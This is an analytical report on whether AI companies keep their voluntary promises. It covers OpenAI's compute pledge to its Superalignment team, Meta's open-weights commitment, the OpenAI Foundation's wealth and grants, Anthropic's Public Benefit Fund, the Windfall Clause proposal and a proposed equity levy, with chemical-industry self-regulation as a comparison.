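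In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code had made members cleaner. They used the emissions reports that US law requires, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. A plant expected to emit 100 weighted pounds that actually emitted 130 was dirtier than its peers, even if its branch of the industry was clean.

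Companies that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 polluted more than similar companies outside it, and they did not improve any faster afterward. In two of the four statistical models, they improved more slowly. The other two models, which compared each company or plant with itself over time, showed no significant difference, but they rely on the few that joined or left after 1990. Members did get cleaner, as the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the program doesn't seem to have been the reason. Later research on plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that the program had raised pollution intensity by 15%.

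King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A company with a poor record can join to look responsible and then do little, because outsiders can't tell it from members that are trying. The evidence that such companies did little after joining is stronger than the evidence that they joined to look responsible. The association required every member to adopt the code, so many of the dirtier companies may have been in the scheme only because they already belonged. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later.

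The comparison applies only partly to AI. The White House commitments also required activities instead of results and carried no penalties. A company had to test its models, but the text set no level of danger at which it had to hold one back. But the White House began with leading developers, so poor performers did not join in large numbers at the start. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their study can't show whether signing made a difference. King and Lenox could answer that question for chemicals because the law required both members and nonmembers to report their emissions. There is no comparable public record of the harm or near misses that AI developers' models cause.

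The chemical industry has had mixed results with independent checks, the obvious remedy. When King and Lenox's findings got attention, an industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the old codes were gone and that a new security program included outside verification. From 2005 the association also required members to get outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

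The nuclear power industry did better, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Its association inspected members' plants and twice passed its findings to the regulator, which closed one of the plants. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. AI companies had some reason to fear regulation when they signed in 2023, since the commitments were supposed to last only until laws covered the same issues. The commitments remained after President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025, but the companies had less reason to expect that neglecting them would lead to federal rules.

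### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments. On July 5, it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team would study how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions, which researchers call alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly from specialized chips.

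OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 by 2027, it would owe the team 20 units, or 2% of the 2027 total. OpenAI also didn't say when the team would get its share. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever told it whether to expect 5% a year, 20% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

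In November 2023 OpenAI paused new subscriptions to the paid version of ChatGPT because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, which gave it a reason to keep chips for paying customers rather than give them to researchers. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. The team got its computing power through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. It still published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

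Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Leike wrote that he had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the beginning. If so, the vote can't be the main explanation for the shortage.

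All six sources spoke anonymously, and Kahn had no internal figures to test their accounts. But almost no one outside the company could have known, and speaking openly was risky for insiders. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this term, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was removing it.

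OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing a different approach that put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building at the time. That might be a sensible way to make AI safer, but it doesn't explain why the team went without computing power while it existed.

OpenAI said more after several senators asked, in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, what share of its computing power went to safety research. It replied, without giving a percentage, that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team, and that the company was still keeping it.

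The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, the company called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said many teams would contribute, so work outside Superalignment could count toward the 20%. However, OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent AI, and it described its work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as additional. If OpenAI now counts all its safety work toward the 20%, it has made the promise easier to keep.

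OpenAI never carried out the promise as its own team understood it. On the looser reading, it has until July 2027, and by then it should easily be able to set aside 20% of the computing power it had in 2023. Outsiders could confirm that it had kept the promise only if it published how much computing power it had in July 2023 and what it counted as safety research.

### Meta's open models

Meta argued for open AI on July 23, 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. Anyone could download the weights, run the model on their own computers and adapt it, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. That restriction meant the license was not open source in the usual sense, but it was far more permissive than anything OpenAI or Anthropic offered for their best models.

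In a letter published that day, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was committed to open-source AI and explained why this suited the company. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor again for AI. He expected models to improve so quickly that Meta would lose little by giving one away. Meta also didn't sell access to its models, so free copies would not cut into its revenue as they would for OpenAI. The promise was more believable because it served Meta's interests, but it might end if those interests changed. That April, Zuckerberg had told an interviewer that Meta had not committed to releasing everything and would hold back a model if releasing it seemed irresponsible.

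Meta then had more to lose by releasing its models openly. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, much of it for AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models it had built by training Llama further, so Meta was helping a direct competitor. Meta still released two Llama 4 models openly that April, but not Behemoth, a much larger one it had announced at the same time.

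In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He told investors the same day that his thinking had not really changed, but that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab. It did not release the weights, but said it hoped to open future versions.

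Safety is a serious reason for keeping weights private, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. But in 2024 Zuckerberg argued that openness made AI safer by letting more people inspect it, so he needed to explain what had changed. The argument about size is weaker, because the largest Llama 3.1 model was already too big for most people's computers, and they used it through cloud companies instead. Competition explains the change best, but it is the hardest reason to reconcile with the 2024 letter, which said that giving models away would do Meta little harm. Meta was by then offering selected partners access to Muse Spark through an API, much as its closed competitors sell access to their models.

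Meta has narrowed its promise instead of withdrawing it. It has continued to release smaller research models, including one in November 2025 that picks out objects in images. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it, just as Redis users kept the versions they already had. But a model is harder to build on than a program. Valkey's programmers could improve the Redis code bit by bit, while anyone who wants a much more capable successor to Llama may have to train one from scratch, at enormous cost. Most developers who had relied on Llama could more easily switch to an open model from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

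## What have AI developers promised to share, and how firmly are they bound?

AI developers have set aside a lot of stock for the public but have handed over little money so far, and they mostly decide who gets it and when. OpenAI has gone furthest, because a charity already owns about a quarter of its ordinary shares. Anthropic plans to hold the shares it sets aside for the public in a company that it owns and controls. No major AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, a contract that researchers proposed in 2020 to make companies share extremely large profits.

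| Promise | Who benefits | When | Who controls it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | Causes that fit its mission | Received in October 2025; no date for spending it | The Foundation's board | No one can simply return it to investors, because it is charitable property |
| $25 billion in spending by the Foundation | Medical research and protection against AI's risks | No deadline | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board |
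| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nonprofits or groups of people, not yet named | No schedule | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 80% of the Anthropic founders' wealth | Causes the founders choose | No announced deadline | Each founder | Each founder |
| One SpaceX share for every American child | Children in the United States | 2027 | Elon Musk | Elon Musk |

### The OpenAI Foundation's wealth

The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times' figures from the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its OpenAI shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The rights appear to be the warrant from the 2025 restructuring, in which case the $26.8 billion is an estimate that depends on the chance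 of OpenAI's share price rising tenfold.

The Foundation's OpenAI shares help nobody outside it until it sells them, borrows against them or gives them away. If the share price doubled, the Foundation would be at least $140 billion richer, but that alone wouldn't give any patient a new treatment. The Foundation would also lose far more than it has ever given away if the price halved. The shares are harder to sell than ordinary listed stock because they don't yet trade on a stock market.

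In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is an average of around $200,000 each, and about 25 cents for every $1,000 of the Foundation's assets at the end of the year. The second figure understates its generosity, because it had owned the stake for only two months by then.

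Its spending in 2026 is a better test. In March its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. So the Foundation is on course to do what it said, though many recipients are still waiting for some of the money.

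A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investments each year. That would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but the rule doesn't apply because it isn't legally a private foundation. The Gates Foundation, with roughly half the assets, budgeted about $9 billion for 2026. But the Gates Foundation has had 25 years to hire people who know how to spend that much, while the OpenAI Foundation was still looking for an executive director in March.

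The Foundation's largest promise is the weakest on timing. In *Built to benefit everyone*, published when OpenAI finished its restructuring, Taylor (2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. He gave no deadline or yearly minimum, so slow spending wouldn't break the promise. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the full amount, and probably longer, because some of this year's $1 billion is for jobs and community programs outside the commitment.

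### Should the Foundation spend faster?

The Foundation has a reasonable case for keeping its shares. Taylor valued its stake at about $130 billion in October 2025. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake would have been worth about $220 billion, or around $190 billion if the new investors' shares diluted it. If the Foundation had sold everything in October to pay for grants, it would have missed a gain of at least $60 billion. Waiting may also let it learn which grants work before it makes the largest ones.

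But nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. EconoTimes also reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its projections. A charity would normally sell some of its shares to reduce such a risk. The Foundation's directors may find that awkward, because nine of the 11 also run OpenAI's business, and a large sale by its most important shareholder could lower the share price just as the company prepares to go public.

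The Foundation's link to OpenAI matters most for its grants on AI safety. It plans to pay for independent testing of AI models, better industry standards and research on preventing failures. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads this work, co-founded OpenAI and knows the technology well. But a laboratory that reported a serious fault in an OpenAI model would be criticizing its funder's main asset. The medical program, which will support Alzheimer's research and open health data, raises less concern. Its leader, Jacob Trefethen, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at another grantmaker, Coefficient Giving.

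The OpenAI Foundation has never said how much workers should expect from it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the new money would go partly to reducing AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and Taylor promised "substantial resources" for the best ideas. The Foundation's website now lists three initial priority programs, on medicine, AI resilience and civil society. None of them is on jobs, though the Foundation may still be paying for such work.

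Charity law protects the Foundation's stake better than it protects any of these plans. The directors can't distribute the stake to OpenAI's investors, and California's attorney general could sue if they tried. But the directors can change the causes, slow down the grants or drop the $25 billion figure, since almost any useful project fits a mission to benefit all of humanity.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

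Anthropic announced its own fund on October 18, 2026, eight days before it filed its prospectus. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company said it would commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. Its board could then add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs because of AI.

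Each founder's 240 million shares made up about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, so 5% would have been around 600 million shares, worth some $53 billion at the closing price on November 20. That is about twice the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, but Anthropic has promised shares while the OpenAI Foundation has promised spending.

The 2% additions are harder to calculate because the wording can be read in two ways. For a company with a baseline of 100, the steps come at 150, 200, 250 and 300 if each adds half of the original baseline, or at 150, 225 and about 338 if each is 50% above the one before.

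| Anthropic's value compared with the baseline | Largest stake with fixed steps | Largest stake with compounding steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 9% | 7% |
| 3 times | 13% | 9% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

The phrase "above a set baseline" slightly favors fixed steps, but a company is unlikely to plan to give away 41% of itself, which favors compounding steps. Anthropic had not published the baseline by October 21, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company would release the milestones and the fund's rules in the coming months. A high baseline could postpone the first addition for years. The percentages are also upper limits, because the board may decide to add nothing.

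The board's discretion offers more assurance at Anthropic than it would at an ordinary company, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. But the directors would still have to weigh the fund against the interests of shareholders, whose share of the company would shrink.

They might not find this so hard after a large rise. Suppose an investor's stake is worth $100 and Anthropic triples in value. The stake would then be worth $300, or about $275 if the fund gained another eight percentage points at the expense of all other holders equally. People who have just made $175 may object less to losing $25 than people whose shares have not risen, though they would still gain $25 by persuading the board not to act.

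### A fund inside the company

Anthropic will hold the shares in a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns, not in a charity. It says this lets it move between different forms of giving. An LLC can pay anyone, which is an advantage if Anthropic wants to pay people who have lost work to AI. A US charity usually has to help people who are poor or in distress, so it might have trouble paying a well-off programmer whose job has disappeared.

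The same freedom makes the promise easier to cancel. A parent company can normally take assets back from a subsidiary it owns, unless it has signed an agreement that prevents this. The only firm limit Anthropic announced is that the LLC's shares will not fund lobbying or political donations. It named no outsider who could demand a payment, and the LLC is not a charity that attorneys general could supervise. Airbnb also put its hosts' shares in a subsidiary, which still held them five years later.

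The fund will also be harder for outsiders to check. The Associated Press reported that LLCs have to disclose less than charitable foundations do, according to EconoTimes. Brian Mittendorf, chair of the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the agency that payments outside conventional charity could make it harder to judge how much the public gained. The public knows what the OpenAI Foundation gave away in 2025 because a charity has to file a tax return listing its grants. Anthropic has promised a public benefit report but can choose what to include.

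Since the listing, the founders have been able to win any general stockholder vote, so they could approve the fund themselves, and they have already pledged far more of their own stock. A vote could also make the fund harder to abandon if it wrote the terms into Anthropic's charter, but if it only allowed the board to transfer shares, the board could still change its plans.

Anthropic's smaller promises are more definite. It has committed $200 million to studying and responding to AI's effects on the economy. In June, Fortune (2026) described another program, Claude Corps, in which Anthropic pays people to work at nonprofits. At least 400 host organizations each get $10,000 and free use of its model Claude. The cash grants total only about $4 million, but the hosts know what they will get and can complain if it doesn't arrive.

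### Personal promises

The seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Each owns about 2% of the company, so their pledges amount to roughly 11% of Anthropic, or $119 billion at the November 20 price, more than twice the value of the fund's first 5%. About half of the company's employees also pledge stock through a program in which Anthropic matches their pledges, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says that the founders' pledges, the fund and the employee program will together dedicate about 20% of its shares to the public good. That would mean about four percentage points come from employees' pledges and the company's matching shares.

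The 20% total combines promises of very different strength. An employee cannot take back a share already donated, but a founder who has only announced a plan can change it, lose the money or die before carrying it out. No single public body will receive the founders' wealth, so nobody in particular could sue for it.

Since 2010 many billionaires have made a similar promise by signing the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding commitment to give away at least half of their wealth. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, found that the original American signers who were still billionaires had together become much richer since they signed. They had given away large sums, but their investments grew faster. The same could happen to Anthropic's founders if the company's shares keep rising, and an 80% pledge without a deadline would let them delay giving.

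Anthropic's founders have one less reason than most company founders to delay giving away their shares. Mark Zuckerberg would lose votes at Meta if he gave away enough of his. Anthropic's founders can give away ordinary shares without weakening their control of the company, because their voting majority doesn't depend on how many they own. They can also choose between giving money directly to working charities and putting it in their own foundations, which might take decades to spend it.

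Musk made a simpler promise the same weekend. He said he would give one share of SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). That would take about 73 million shares, one for each child in the United States. The recipients and date are unusually clear, so the promise will be easy to check at the end of that year. But a share isn't a fixed part of a company, so if SpaceX split each share into ten before the gift, every child would get a tenth as much.

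### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed giving the public a stake in the AI economy through a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use the technology, then distribute the returns to citizens. According to EconoTimes, the paper left open how to finance it. OpenAI recommended this policy without promising anything itself, and others would have to decide who pays for the fund.

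A fund that invested widely would have an advantage over both companies' own funds, because it would gain whichever company succeeded. The OpenAI Foundation's shares will be worth little if a competitor builds much better models and takes OpenAI's customers, and Anthropic's fund has the same weakness. The public gets a large payment from either fund only if the company behind it does well.

Alaska shows how such a fund can work and where it can fail. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each person got $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. The state supreme court upheld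 the veto the next year because the constitution protects the principal but not the payments. A national AI fund could also own a great deal and still pay citizens little in a year when the government needed money.

OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving equity to the US government. The talks had produced no public agreement by early December 2026, so the size of any stake, the votes attached to it and the use of any dividends remain open. The government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, in return for about $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

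A gift of shares to the government would be much harder to take back than a fund inside the company. But ordinary people would benefit only if politicians passed the money on. The government would also profit when OpenAI's shares rose, while deciding which models the company could release and whether to buy them for the armed forces. A company in legal trouble might offer shares partly to give the government a financial interest in its success.

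### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a stricter kind of promise before any of these companies had large profits. AI developers would sign a contract to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a substantial share of the world's economic output. The rate would rise with profits, as in an income tax. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

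If world output were $100 trillion, somewhat less than it is today, the thresholds would be $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A company with a yearly profit of $2 trillion would pay nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion, for a total of $209 billion.

| Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
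| $80 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |
| $15 trillion | $4.3 trillion | 29% |

The clause would therefore require companies to pay little or nothing in the present economy. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in 2025, just over 0.1% of world output, and would have owed well under $1 billion. Anthropic would have owed nothing in the first nine months of 2026 because it made an operating loss. O'Keefe and colleagues were preparing for a situation in which AI does so much of the world's work that a few companies collect an unprecedented share of the world's income.

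The promise was meant for companies to sign before anyone knew which of them would make huge profits. A developer that made $2 trillion in a year would owe $209 billion for that year. If it thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making that much, the expected cost is $209 million. If the year is two decades away and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, that is only about $31 million today. In return, signing may win it goodwill from employees, customers and governments right away. If it waited until it was making $2 trillion, signing would cost it the full $209 billion.

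Its directors could also defend signing early more easily than signing late. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American law would probably allow an early signature, because courts have let companies make reasonable gifts that may help the business in the long run. A board that gave up $209 billion after the profits arrived would have much more trouble explaining what shareholders got in return.

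A company would be strongly tempted to break a promise that costs $31 million to make and $209 billion to keep. Twitter and Reddit gave up much smaller amounts in their early years and still changed their minds. A Windfall Clause would need to be a contract with somebody who could sue, such as a charity or trustee with enough money for a long case. Even then, a company that earned 2% of the world's output could hire most of the best lawyers, move to a friendlier country or persuade its government to change the law. It might also control technology that the court and the police depended on.

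Companies could avoid the payments without openly breaking the contract. They could spend their income on computers and salaries so that they never reported a profit, or license their best model cheaply to a separate company with the same owners, which would collect the money. The contract could cover every company under common control and forbid sales of important technology to anyone who hadn't signed. Lawyers routinely write such terms for tax and loan agreements, but they can't foresee every arrangement over 20 or 30 years.

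Competition also makes signing harder. If Anthropic signed and OpenAI did not, an investor who cared mainly about the small chance of enormous profits would prefer OpenAI. The effect might be modest, because the clause takes little until profits are huge, but the developers' valuations partly reflect hopes of such profits. A joint signature would remove the disadvantage among the signatories, but not against a foreign competitor. Lawyers would also have to make sure it didn't break antitrust law.

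Someone would also have to give the money away. The $209 billion payment in the example is close to what rich countries' governments spent on development aid in 2024, about $212 billion. An organization distributing that much every year could influence elections, universities and national budgets. Paying each of the world's eight billion people the same amount would remove much of the organization's discretion, but each person would get only about $26, and the organization would need a way to reach people without bank accounts or identity papers.

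No major AI developer is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's abolished profit cap came closest, and the Foundation's warrant keeps part of the idea. The warrant depends on OpenAI's share price, which avoids disputes over what counts as profit, and a specific organization, the Foundation, can claim the shares. Anthropic's 2% additions use a similar trigger, but its board can refuse to make them.

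### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill, which Congress has not passed, would make sharing compulsory through a levy of 50% of AI companies' equity. That is ten times the initial stake in Anthropic's fund and well above the roughly 20% that Anthropic expects from all its pledges together. If a company with 100 shares met the levy by issuing new ones, it would have to hand over another 100, cutting a 10% investor's stake to 5%.

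A law would bind companies that would never volunteer. At present, a developer that promises nothing keeps all its gains and may draw investors away from a more generous one. A levy on all developers would remove that advantage, at least within one country. Legislators would also have to decide in public who received the money, whereas Anthropic's board can decide in private and the founders can support whatever they like.

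Taking equity has practical advantages over taxing profits. A profit tax collects little from a developer that spends everything it earns on computers, even if its shares are worth a trillion dollars. If the public held half of those shares, its stake would be worth half a trillion dollars from the first day. Reporting profits in Ireland also wouldn't reduce the public's share if the public owned half of the Irish subsidiary's parent company. However, the owners could still start a new company abroad and hire the staff away, much as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees in 2023.

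Investors would have a serious complaint, because they bought shares in risky companies without knowing that the government would take half. Many of these owners are pension funds and employees. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property but lets Congress raise taxes, so courts would probably have to decide whether the levy was a taking or a tax. Even if the government won, people might invest less in the next new technology for fear of another levy. A lower rate, or one that applied only to future gains, would do less harm but raise less money.

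Owning half of the shares could also give the government a great deal of power over the companies, depending on the voting rights. Some people would welcome this because elected officials would gain influence over a technology that affects everyone. Others would worry about a president who could dismiss the directors of every leading AI company. Non-voting shares would reduce that danger, but they would still give the government a reason to prefer high profits to strict safety rules, as equity in OpenAI might.

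A levy and voluntary giving would probably help different people. Congress would have strong reason to spend the levy's proceeds on Americans, who elect it. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a windfall to help people worldwide, and a private charity can send money to Kenya or Bangladesh without a vote in Congress. The OpenAI Foundation already provides AI forecasts to small farmers through one of its programs. Voluntary giving can also start sooner, since the Foundation approved its first billion dollars while the levy was still a bill.

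Companies may also offer voluntary gifts hoping to avoid a levy. Legislators could accept the gifts and still tax the companies, because none of the promises requires the government to give anything up. But it is harder to win votes for a levy when the companies can point to 20% of their stock and $167 billion in a charity, even if very little of it has reached anyone yet.
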